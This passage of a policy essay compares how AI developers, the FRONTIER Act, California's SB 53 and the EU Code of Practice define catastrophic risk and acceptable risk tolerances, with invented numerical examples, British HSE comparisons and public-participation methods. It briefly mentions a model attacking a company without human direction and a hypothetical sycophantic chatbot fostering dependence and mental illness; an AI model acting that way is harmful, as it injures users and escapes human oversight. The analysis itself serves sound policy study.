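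The EU takes a broader approach. Its AI Act applies to "systemic risks", and its Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply. In METR's (2025) sample framework for developers, which uses the EU's terms, a risk is systemic if a developer could reasonably foresee it doing widespread damage to people's health or safety, to security, to basic rights or to society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and the damage need not come from a single incident. Developers assess four named risks (cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and must also look for others that their model may pose. The FRONTIER Act's list, by contrast, is in the statute itself, so adding a new kind of incident would probably take another act of Congress.

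These definitions differ greatly in scale from the companies' own. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and says that this is not the legal meaning. If an AI model acting without human oversight carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property, that would be a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act. It would fall far short of OpenAI's figure for severe harm, which is in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and even further short of Anthropic's definition. Two people can therefore agree that a model's "catastrophic risk" is low but disagree about which harms they have ruled out.

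In the break-ins of 2026, a model attacked a real company without a human directing it, which is conduct the bill lists. Because nobody died, the break-ins did not meet the bill's thresholds for harm. They might still have counted as a "critical safety incident", a separate term in the bill that includes loss of control of a model and has no minimum level of harm.

### One harm under each definition

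Many small harms to separate people are a difficult case for all of these definitions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 million people use a chatbot that tends to agree with whatever they believe and encourages them to rely on it. Over a year, one user in 10,000 develops a serious mental illness they would otherwise have avoided. That is 50,000 people, each of whom falls ill over weeks or months while using the chatbot as its maker intended.

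Under OpenAI's five criteria, this harm is plausible, because a psychologist could describe how it comes about. It is severe if serious mental illness counts as grave injury, since 50,000 is well above "thousands". It is only partly measurable. A developer can test how a model answers a simulated user in distress, but would have to follow real users over time to learn how many fall ill. The harm may not be net new, since people could already become isolated or deluded online in 2021, and OpenAI would have to decide whether AI had changed the scale. The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because the harm builds up slowly, doctors can treat many of those affected, and the company can change the model. OpenAI would therefore have good grounds under its own rules to leave out this class of harm, even though the number of victims is far higher than the rules require.

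The other definitions exclude it at different points.

| Definition | Does it cover the harm? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No | Fifty thousand illnesses do not threaten humanity's survival or destabilise global systems |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Doubtful | Its manipulation class concerns "strategic distortion" of behaviour, with examples such as election interference. A chatbot that flatters its users may have no strategy |
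| FRONTIER Act | No | There are 50,000 separate incidents, and unhealthy conversation is not on the list of conduct |
| California's SB 53 | No | The same two reasons |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly | This is large-scale harm to public health, but it fits none of the four named risks well, so a developer would have to identify it |

Removing the words "single incident" from the FRONTIER Act would not make it cover the harm, because its list of conduct would still exclude it. The EU's definition is broad enough to cover the harm, but the result depends on whether the company looks for it. METR's sample commits a developer to identifying additional risks, but still leaves that task to the developer.

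A defender of the American approach can argue that this is the right outcome. Suppose a model also creates a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, compared with 50,000 illnesses. But society can respond as the illnesses mount, by suing the company and demanding a better product, whereas it cannot undo a pandemic. Consumer protection and medical research exist to address slower harms, so a law about catastrophes need not duplicate them.

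This division of labour is reasonable if someone notices the illnesses. A doctor sees a few patients and may never learn that a chatbot was involved. The company has the conversations of all 500 million users, but neither its framework nor the American definitions of catastrophe would require it to search them for a pattern of illness.

### A short list or a long one

Supporters of short lists argue that attention is limited. Each class of risk needs a threat model, tests that experts have checked, a threshold and safeguards, and developers must redo this work as models improve. A company that tracked thirty classes might do all of them badly. OpenAI, for example, added harmful manipulation to its legal framework without a way of deciding when a model is too dangerous.

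Experts who don't sell AI models have also narrowed their scope. After wide consultation, Bengio and colleagues focused the 2026 edition of their report on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered, partly because other bodies, such as a new UN scientific panel, would examine broader concerns. So a narrow list is not in itself a sign of commercial bias. But their shortened list still has chapters on manipulation, the labour market and human autonomy, none of which is a main risk class at Anthropic or OpenAI. The need for focus does not explain which harms those companies left out.

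Critics suspect that when developers list the risks they will mitigate, they favour harms that are dramatic, easy to test and unrelated to how they make money. OpenAI and Anthropic do favour dramatic harms, and both say so. To list a risk, OpenAI requires thousands of potential victims and harm that is sudden or irreparable, while Anthropic requires a threat to global systems. Both defend this as putting the worst harms first.

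The claim about testing is only partly right. OpenAI makes measurability a condition, yet developers keep some classes that they can barely measure, such as Anthropic's threshold for automated research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold it then used was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold and a higher one with a single threshold at about the higher level. Anthropic reworded the new threshold in April and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI has written three tiers for loss of control, though it calls most of them exploratory. Both companies persisted because they thought the danger was great enough. Manipulation is also hard to measure, which is a reason to research it more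 but does not on its own explain why it has no tiers.

It is harder to tell whether the lists protect the companies' business, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not removed every class of risk that could cost them money. Some of the classes they track are close to what they sell. The skill that makes a model good at writing software also makes it better at hacking, and a tracked class of this kind delayed Astra. All three companies also track AI's ability to speed up their own research as a danger, even though they want AI to do this.

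The harms missing from the list, such as dependence on a chatbot or losing work to one, come from a product working as designed, and remedying them could mean that customers use it less. Safeguards against weapons leave most customers' work untouched, although they can obstruct biologists. This pattern is consistent with commercial bias, but a charity that selected risks for their potential to cause sudden mass death would produce much the same list, so outsiders cannot infer a company's motive from the list alone.

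Outsiders could learn more if developers published the classes of risk they considered and rejected, with a reason for each. OpenAI did this in 2025 for persuasion and for nuclear and radiological weapons. In the nuclear case it gave fairly full reasons, which readers can dispute: much of the necessary information is classified, outsiders cannot study it properly, and a weapon needs materials that are hard to get. Anthropic has committed to stating its criteria for choosing threat models in each risk report, which is useful, but it gave no comparable reasons when it removed nuclear and cyber threats from its main policy.

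A developer could also keep two lists, one of risk classes with thresholds and a longer one of harms that it monitors and reports on. OpenAI's Research Categories resemble the longer list, but most of them concern misbehaviour by the model, and OpenAI alone decides what to include. For the chatbot in the example, monitoring might mean letting independent researchers study a sample of conversations with users' consent. This would take much less work than a full set of thresholds and would show whether the harm was large enough to need them.

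### What outsiders have added

Lawmakers have had the clearest effect on which risks developers say they cover. OpenAI restored manipulation as a covered risk in the framework it wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements. Anthropic's compliance framework includes the cyber, nuclear and radiological threats that its main policy had dropped. As GovAI has noted, however, these laws were built on the companies' earlier frameworks, so the legal lists partly repeat the developers' own. The main departure from the developers' lists is Europe's inclusion of manipulation.

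Incident data could in principle reveal a class of risk that nobody had thought to track. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), concerns the unreleased system Model 2 and contains an AI-generated summary of what Anthropic had disclosed in its own risk report. Such an entry makes the news easier to find, but it cannot reveal a danger that the company has kept to itself or failed to notice. Reports of single incidents are also a poor guide to how often a harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues write that criminals' use of AI-generated content for fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common or severe it is remain limited. Slow psychological harm is even harder to count, because few cases make the news.

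Researchers have also tried to find risks without starting from the developers' lists. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six possible catastrophes. Two of them, environmental and geopolitical risk, are not main classes in any of the five frameworks compared above. The paper also separates sudden from gradual loss of control, and describes each catastrophe along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm and how far it reaches. Someone using these dimensions can ask what a slow, unintended and widespread harm would look like, and may identify the chatbot example before anyone is hurt. Developers do little of this so far. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people could misuse their systems, and the nonprofit SaferAI has found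 that safety frameworks barely address unknown risks.

Affected groups have had the least visible influence. Public consultations have asked ordinary people about AI in general terms, but when OpenAI describes how it identifies risks, the advisers it names are academics, domain experts, industry bodies and government agencies. OpenAI lists user feedback as one way it may detect an incident, which happens after the company has decided what to test for. People who became ill while using a chatbot, and the families and doctors who looked after them, could help write the threat model, because they know how the conversations developed and when a different answer might have helped.

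## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Once a developer decides to track a class of risk, it has to decide how much of that risk it will accept. The limit is called a risk tolerance, and it is stated as the likelihood and severity of a harm. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give the example of less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. They found no tolerance of this kind in the frameworks of the twelve AI companies they examined.

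### From a tolerance to a safeguard

A risk tolerance lets a developer work out when a model needs safeguards and how good they must be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone uses its model to carry out a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people, and that it expects 200 people a year to try.

If a weak model raises each person's chance of success by 1 in 10 million, the total risk is 1 in 50,000 a year. That is within the tolerance, so the developer can release the model without safeguards against this harm. If a stronger model raises each person's chance by 1 in 20,000, the total risk is 1 in 100 a year, which is 100 times the tolerance. The capability threshold lies between the two models, where the increase is 1 in 2 million per person and the total reaches the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year. The developer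 then needs a test for whether a model has reached that threshold.

By the same numbers, safeguards on the stronger model must stop at least 99 of every 100 attempts. If testers find that the safeguards stop only 95, the remaining risk is 1 in 2,000 a year, and the developer has to improve them or hold the model back. Stelling and colleagues recommend adding a safety margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

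Another developer could accept all of these estimates and still need different rules. If it tolerated a risk of only 1 in 100,000, even the weak model would need safeguards, and the stronger model's safeguards would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts.

### Thresholds without a tolerance

Most companies publish capability thresholds and safeguards but not the level of acceptable risk that should connect them. Several describe how bad a harm must be without giving a probability. OpenAI defines severe harm but does not state what chance of it the company would accept. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI specifies more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse, also without a probability, and does not state a risk tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define "heightened" or "severe".

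A developer that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, even if nobody calculated it. In the invented example, releasing the stronger model with safeguards that stop 95% of attempts means accepting a 1 in 2,000 chance of a mass killing each year. If the developer publishes only its threshold and a description of its safeguards, outsiders can't tell that it accepted this much risk, so they can't object.

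Readers also cannot easily tell when a developer changes the level of risk it accepts. Google DeepMind's earlier framework set a threshold for AI that speeds up research, giving twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Its 2025 framework changed the wording to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and the company's Grok 4 model exceeded the one for cyber abilities. The final version, released in August 2025, left the thresholds out. Either company may have had good technical reasons for its change. If they had published how much risk they would tolerate, readers could have checked whether the new versions allowed more risk than the old ones.

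### Measuring against competitors

Some developers use marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what already exists, as another substitute for a risk tolerance. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, if a competitor had released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. In 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider competitors' models when deciding whether to release its own.

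This reasoning makes sense for one company at one moment. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model protects few people and deprives users of its benefits. The Frontier Model Forum has also warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Stelling and colleagues point out that this reasoning becomes a problem when every company uses it. Suppose each developer will release a model as long as it adds no more than 10% to the risk already on the market. The first release raises the total from 100 to 110, and the next developer measures its 10% from there. After eight such releases the risk has more than doubled. After 25 it is over ten times what it was at the start, even though every company kept to its rule and none of them decided that a tenfold increase was acceptable.

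A company that measured its releases against a fixed baseline could not justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a rival's. OpenAI already uses such a baseline, the tools available in about 2021, when it decides which risks to track.

Even absolute tolerances add up across companies. If five developers each accept an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of the same kind of attack, the public faces a chance of about 1 in 2,000. A single company cannot solve this by choosing its own tolerance well, because it does not control how many other developers there are. Someone would have to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the developers.

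### How twelve frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A company got 0% on a criterion its framework did not mention, 50% for moderate coverage with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary coverage. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed everything.

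| Company | Overall score | Setting a risk tolerance | Consulting the public or regulators about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 0% |
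| Naver | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% |

The median overall score was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best performer on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. Copying would help much less with setting a risk tolerance, where the same calculation gives only 23%. Meta scored highest on this because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, but it gives no probabilities for them.

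Google DeepMind received its 10% for consultation because it referred to "relevant high-quality research" and to information shared through industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public. All twelve companies scored zero on explaining why their risk tolerance differs from the norms of other industries.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that scores for risk analysis are low partly because the necessary methods may not exist yet. That explanation is plausible for estimating the chance of an AI-assisted attack, but a company does not need a new method to ask regulators or the public how much risk they would accept.

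The study scores only what companies wrote, so a firm with careful staff but a short document scores badly, and a firm that ignores its own promises can score well. It checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. The scores also depend on judgment, and a one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means little. AI Lab Watch, another assessor using a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

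SaferAI is not neutral either. Several of the study's authors helped write the risk management proposal that supplied its criteria, and SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company that came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy. The company has since rewritten the policy, but still does not state how unlikely a catastrophe must be.

### The FRONTIER Act's test

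The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would write a test of acceptable risk into law. Mitigation would be acceptable if it is enough to make a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and size of both. Developers would still set the risk thresholds in their own frameworks. A licensed private reviewer, called an independent verification organization, would assess whether the largest developers' practices meet the test.

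Consider an invented model that brings the public $20 billion of benefits a year. It also creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 50,000 people. Economists often put a money value on preventing a death, and here it is $10 million. The attack would then cost $500 billion, and the expected loss is

$500 billion × 1/1,000 = $0.5 billion a year

The benefits are forty times the expected loss, so the model passes if the reviewer simply compares the two figures.

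This model would fail only if the numbers changed drastically. The chance of the attack would have to exceed 1 in 25 a year, which is about a one in three chance over ten years, or the value of preventing a death would have to exceed $400 million. A model with $200 billion of benefits would pass even if the attack had a 39% chance of happening each year. Reviewers would presumably reject that model, but to do so they would have to apply a limit that is not in the definition.

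The bill does not require reviewers to multiply and subtract. They could give catastrophes extra weight, and the Commerce Department, which would approve each reviewer's methods, could require them to. But under the definition, whether a risk is acceptable still depends on the benefits, so a fixed limit on risk would fit it poorly. Reviewers might also propose different weights, so whether a model's risk is judged acceptable could depend on who assessed it.

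The test is also unbalanced because it weighs all of a model's anticipated benefits against only its catastrophic risk. Slow harms, such as illness among a chatbot's users, fall outside the bill's definition of catastrophe, so they do not count against the model, even though the good the chatbot does for other users counts in its favour.

Supporters and critics of the bill disagree about who should do this weighing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves the cost-benefit analysis, and the first decision to release a dangerous model, to companies with a strong incentive to release it. The reviewers would provide some check on the largest companies' analyses, but the developer would still make the initial choice.

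King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, defends the decision to keep detailed technical standards out of the statute, arguing that models change too fast for them. This is a good argument against legislating a particular test score, but a weaker one against a limit on deaths, since the number of deaths a society will tolerate does not become obsolete when a new model comes out. Congress could add such a limit by amendment. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee session on the bill in September, though the change he wanted concerned the containment of AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

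### The same model under a British limit

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has used a limit that does not depend on benefits. Its 2001 *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* covers major industrial sites, such as a chemical plant next to a housing estate, and proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The invented AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50,000 people, so it exceeds this limit.

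The model's risk is five times the limit, even though the limit is the same for 50 deaths as for 50,000. HSE later extended the limit to larger accidents in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn. HSE assumed that an accident killing ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The limit for 50,000 deaths would then be 1 in 5 million a year, and the model's risk is 5,000 times that.

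HSE also limits the risk to each individual, and the model's risk is within those limits. If the victims could be anyone in a country of 300 million, each person's chance of dying in the attack is 1 in 6 million a year. HSE regards anything below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

| Test | The model's figure | The limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as a simple comparison | $0.5 billion expected loss a year | $20 billion of benefits a year | Passes |
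| HSE, risk to one person | 1 in 6 million a year | 1 in 1 million a year for "broadly acceptable" | Passes |
| HSE, 50 or more deaths at once | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year | Fails |
| HSE, extended to 50,000 deaths | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 5 million a year | Fails |

Experts could agree on every figure for this model and still disagree about whether it is safe enough, because the tests for acceptable risk are based on different moral views. The FRONTIER Act allows large benefits to some people to compensate for a risk of death to others. HSE starts from everyone's right to a certain level of protection. It objects that comparing only costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk, whereas society regards some dangers as unacceptable because they are too likely or their consequences too extreme.

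People also disagree about whether 50,000 deaths in one attack are worse than the same number spread over many accidents. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that enforcement decisions should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". The model fails the extended limit because HSE does not count the $20 billion. That limit gives every death equal weight, so this disagreement does not affect the result. The limit works out at an expected 0.01 deaths a year, compared with 50 for the model.

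The AI model's risk exceeds the extended limit even when that limit is multiplied by 1,000, to 1 in 5,000 a year. A developer could reasonably object to the original limit because HSE wrote it for something else. HSE based it on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements, and warns that the figure may not suit dangers such as a burst dam. It describes its criteria as guidelines that need common sense, and allows exceptions. A chemical plant is also one site among many, while a single AI model might serve a whole country. If a country had 1,000 plants, all exactly at the limit, it could expect an accident with at least 50 deaths about every five years, so a fair comparison might give the AI model a much larger allowance, such as the 1,000-fold increase used here.

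HSE's approach also has drawbacks. HSE acknowledges that regulators who insist on equal protection for everyone often plan for unrealistic worst cases, which alarms people and wastes money. An AI limit based on the worst imaginable scenario might block a model that would have saved many lives.

The two approaches also differ on models that pass. Suppose a safeguard costing $400 million a year would halve the chance of the attack, reducing the expected loss by $250 million. The FRONTIER Act's definition would not require it, because the model's benefits already outweigh its risk. Under British law, a company must reduce a tolerable risk further unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The withdrawn guidance mentions a suggestion that, for risks near the limit, this could mean spending up to ten times the value of that reduction. This safeguard costs 1.6 times that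 value, so a company just inside the limit would probably have to buy it. Congress could adopt this duty without adopting any particular ceiling.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

Developers can reply that it is too early to set precise risk tolerances. Aviation regulators have decades of accident records, but nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues say the field lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology is changing so quickly. In the earlier example, the developer assumed that 200 people a year would attempt an attack. If it assumed 20, the estimated risk would fall tenfold, and outsiders would struggle to show that the lower figure was wrong. A numerical limit could therefore encourage developers to choose optimistic assumptions, and people could mistake the resulting guess for a measurement.

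This uncertainty is a good reason not to treat an estimate of 1 in 11,000 as safely below a limit of 1 in 10,000, but a weaker reason to have no limit. Although uncertainty makes it harder to tell whether a model meets a standard, people can decide on the standard without knowing how risky a particular model is. The FRONTIER Act's test faces the same difficulty, because it requires the same probabilities as well as an estimate of future benefits.

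Rough estimates are sometimes enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose experts can say only that the chance of the 50,000-death attack is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 a year. The expected loss is then between $5 million and $5 billion. At both ends of that range, the model passes the simple comparison with its benefits and fails the extended British limit. Only the limit of 1 in 5,000 falls inside the range, so the result under that limit depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt.

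HSE's policy for that situation is to become more cautious as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible, and to test how much the result depends on the assumptions used to fill gaps in knowledge. It also does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk. A developer could adopt similar rules now, for example by publishing a range of estimates for each risk and holding a model back if the upper end exceeds its tolerance. Someone independent would still need to check the range, because a company under pressure could narrow it.

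### What the public accepts

The twelve frameworks contain almost no evidence of what risk the public would accept from AI. British experience with other dangers suggests that public acceptance depends on more than the number of expected deaths.

In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. Ministers asked for proposals to license companies that run such activities, although the historic risk of death was low and Britain normally kept licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. The public consultation supported the plan, and licensing began in 1996. HSE attributes this to society's expectation of an especially high standard of care from organisations that take young people on adventures.

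Gas in the home is a similar case. In the late 1990s it killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain a year, below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. It still caused public concern, particularly where landlords had endangered tenants to save the cost of a simple safety check. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity. If people judge AI in the same way, they may object to a small risk that a developer could have removed cheaply and accept a larger one that the developer had worked hard to reduce.

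Neither case provides a numerical risk limit for AI. People who answer a consultation are not a representative sample, and canoeing and gas do not threaten tens of thousands of lives at once. The limit drawn from Canvey Island was numerical, but ministers chose it after Parliament had discussed reports on the risk. A government could do the same for AI by debating a developer's published risk estimate and declaring whether that level of risk is tolerable.

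Some experts have doubted that the public can take part in such decisions. In its report on nuclear power stations, HSE recalled that many thought risk figures were too uncertain and too difficult for the general public to understand, or that most people would rather not know. HSE published its account anyway because many people were worried about industrial risks and it thought they should have accurate information.

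Surveys of AI risk would need careful wording. "A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of 50,000 deaths" and "an average of 50 deaths a year in return for $20 billion" describe the same hypothetical model, but people may well respond to them differently. Deliberative methods, which give participants time to learn about a choice and discuss it, could show whether people still respond differently after considering both descriptions. Participants would also need to know who receives the $20 billion and how much it would cost to make the attack less likely.

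## Ways for the public and affected groups to take part

Governments had to work out how to bring the public into technical decisions about risk long before frontier AI existed. In 1996, a committee of the US National Research Council wrote *Understanding Risk* to advise federal agencies. The committee noted that some of the most bitter disputes, over hazardous waste sites and pesticide spraying, were about whether analysts had ignored valid concerns or agencies had left out the people affected. Experts had to get the science right and also get "the right science", meaning answers to the questions that people needed to settle.

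Its remedy was to combine analysis with deliberation. Analysts estimate how likely and how severe a harm is. Officials, experts and affected people discuss which harms to study, what to assume where data are lacking, and what the results mean. Discussion may raise new options for analysts to examine, and a new finding may change the question being discussed.

This process differs from a public hearing because it begins before an agency has proposed anything, experts stay involved throughout, and citizens contribute on equal terms. The committee said that anyone who wants to restrict participation should have to justify it. It did not expect every affected person to attend, since representatives can bring a group's knowledge and concerns, and it warned that agencies may have to pay for some people's time, travel and technical help. For routine decisions, an agency could deliberate once about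 a standard procedure and then reuse it.

The National Academies committee had limited evidence that these forms of participation work. It acknowledged that nobody had carefully evaluated many of the examples in the report, and that the field had no clear definition of success.

Frontier developers do a lot of analysis but little deliberation with the public or affected groups. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored describes asking the public about acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues say affected members of the public should be among those who help define acceptable risk, and they cite two proposals from 2025. Choi and Rogers want public input to inform the criteria, and Schuett and co-authors suggest multistakeholder panels to gather it. The field is still at an early stage. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*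 that governments were discussing thresholds, but that it remained unclear which ones would be appropriate.

### Comments, consultations and polls

The simplest way to take part is to comment in writing on a proposal that an agency has published. Anyone may do this, but respondents have to inform themselves. When a US agency makes a binding rule, it has to answer significant comments, and a court can strike down the rule if it doesn't. A government that only asks for views has no such duty, so the White House was free to ignore the more than 10,000 comments it received in 2025 while preparing its AI Action Plan.

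Online consultations make commenting easier. In May 2026, California opened one on AI to every resident through its Engaged California programme. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the ideas with the most support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. One participant wanted companies to test models for bias before releasing them. The governor's office said the recommendations would help guide policy. Because participants chose to join, they may not represent Californians as a whole.

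A poll fixes that problem by sampling people at random, but respondents usually answer without preparation. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) reports that 63% of Americans favour pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. In another poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Austin contrasts these figures with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Altman was in effect stating a risk tolerance without a number, and Austin thinks most people would reject it. The polls do not show this, because respondents answered questions about pauses and standards, not about how much harm they would accept for a given benefit. Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens’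 Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling gives only broad indicators of how the public may judge different proposals.

### Drafting rules with interested groups

In multistakeholder drafting, organisations with an interest in a rule help to write it. The largest example in AI is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society groups and governments could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. Developers also had their own workshops with the experts.

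This process determined which risk classes developers must address. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination, but the third draft moved it to a list of further risks for developers to consider. The final Code requires signatories to assess only four named classes in every case. Harmful manipulation stayed on the required list, although OpenAI had by then removed persuasion from its own framework. The Code requires developers to define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, rather than setting a tolerance for them.

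The United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. It produced a non-binding summary of the discussions. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had proposed adding a "Citizens' Track" to bring in the views of ordinary people, who otherwise depend on ministries and organisations to speak for them.

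### Citizens' panels and deliberative polls

A citizens' panel, or civic assembly, works somewhat like a jury. Organisers choose members by lot, give them time and expert advice, and ask them to agree on recommendations. Snohomish County in Washington State used one to advise on its own government's use of AI, a matter over which the county had authority. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. They spent over 1,000 hours on it in total, or about 25 hours each, far longer than a poll takes.

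An assembly on frontier AI would need a sponsor with similar authority, which no single government has over every developer. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue for a global assembly independent of companies and national governments. They think companies and countries would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same. They argue that outside evaluators can't create that trust alone, because developers engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply. An assembly that represented humanity could be a more credible witness. It could plausibly produce a limit that no company had written, but the United States and China would still have to decide to respect it.

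Deliberative polls are designed to measure what people would think if they had a chance to consider an issue properly. Researchers recruit a representative sample, provide balanced briefing material, and let participants discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. They survey participants but do not ask them to reach agreement. In November 2025, Stanford University used this method to ask 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, systems that plan and act for a user. The companies Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to ask for approval before completing an action.

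That result resembles a risk tolerance, since people accepted more danger in return for a safeguard. But participants discussed how a product should behave and did not consider how many failures per year would be too many. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the results as a way for companies to understand what people expect, and does not commit Meta to any change. Stanford planned another round for 2026 with more companies.

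The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also ran a poll on legislation in October 2025. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado considered proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers automated decisions about consumers and not generative AI. The researchers compared participants' answers with those of control groups, which helps to separate the effect of deliberating from other influences, such as a news story that everyone saw that week. Even a perfectly random sample of 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the Colorado group was too small to settle a close question.

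### What developers have asked the public

Developers first experimented with public input in 2023. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how its models should behave. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements proposing principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result and found it less biased than one trained on the company's own principles, and about as capable. This was a rare case of a public vote directly changing how a model answered questions, but the vote did not cover whether the model was safe enough to release.

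For *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked the public about AI risk. Participants cared more about good governance than about any single danger. They worried about misuse and about overreliance on technology that people do not understand. CIP recommended that developers create evaluations for overreliance. According to the Citizens Foundation (2023), six participants discussed the findings with OpenAI at a roundtable. OpenAI's role was to send the poll to some ChatGPT users, attend the roundtable and consider the results.

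OpenAI's 2025 framework has no tracked category for overreliance. In October 2025, after many reports of users in distress, the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. The public had identified this harm about two years earlier, but nothing required OpenAI to test for it or explain why it would not.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) now runs a regular survey called Global Dialogues. Each round draws a stratified sample of about 1,000 people from around 70 countries, designed to match the population on several characteristics. Participants use an online tool that collects their answers and their reasons. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds and more than 6,000 people, while its *Democracy and AI* reports six rounds in 2025 and over 10,000 people. The lower total fits better with about 1,000 people a round.

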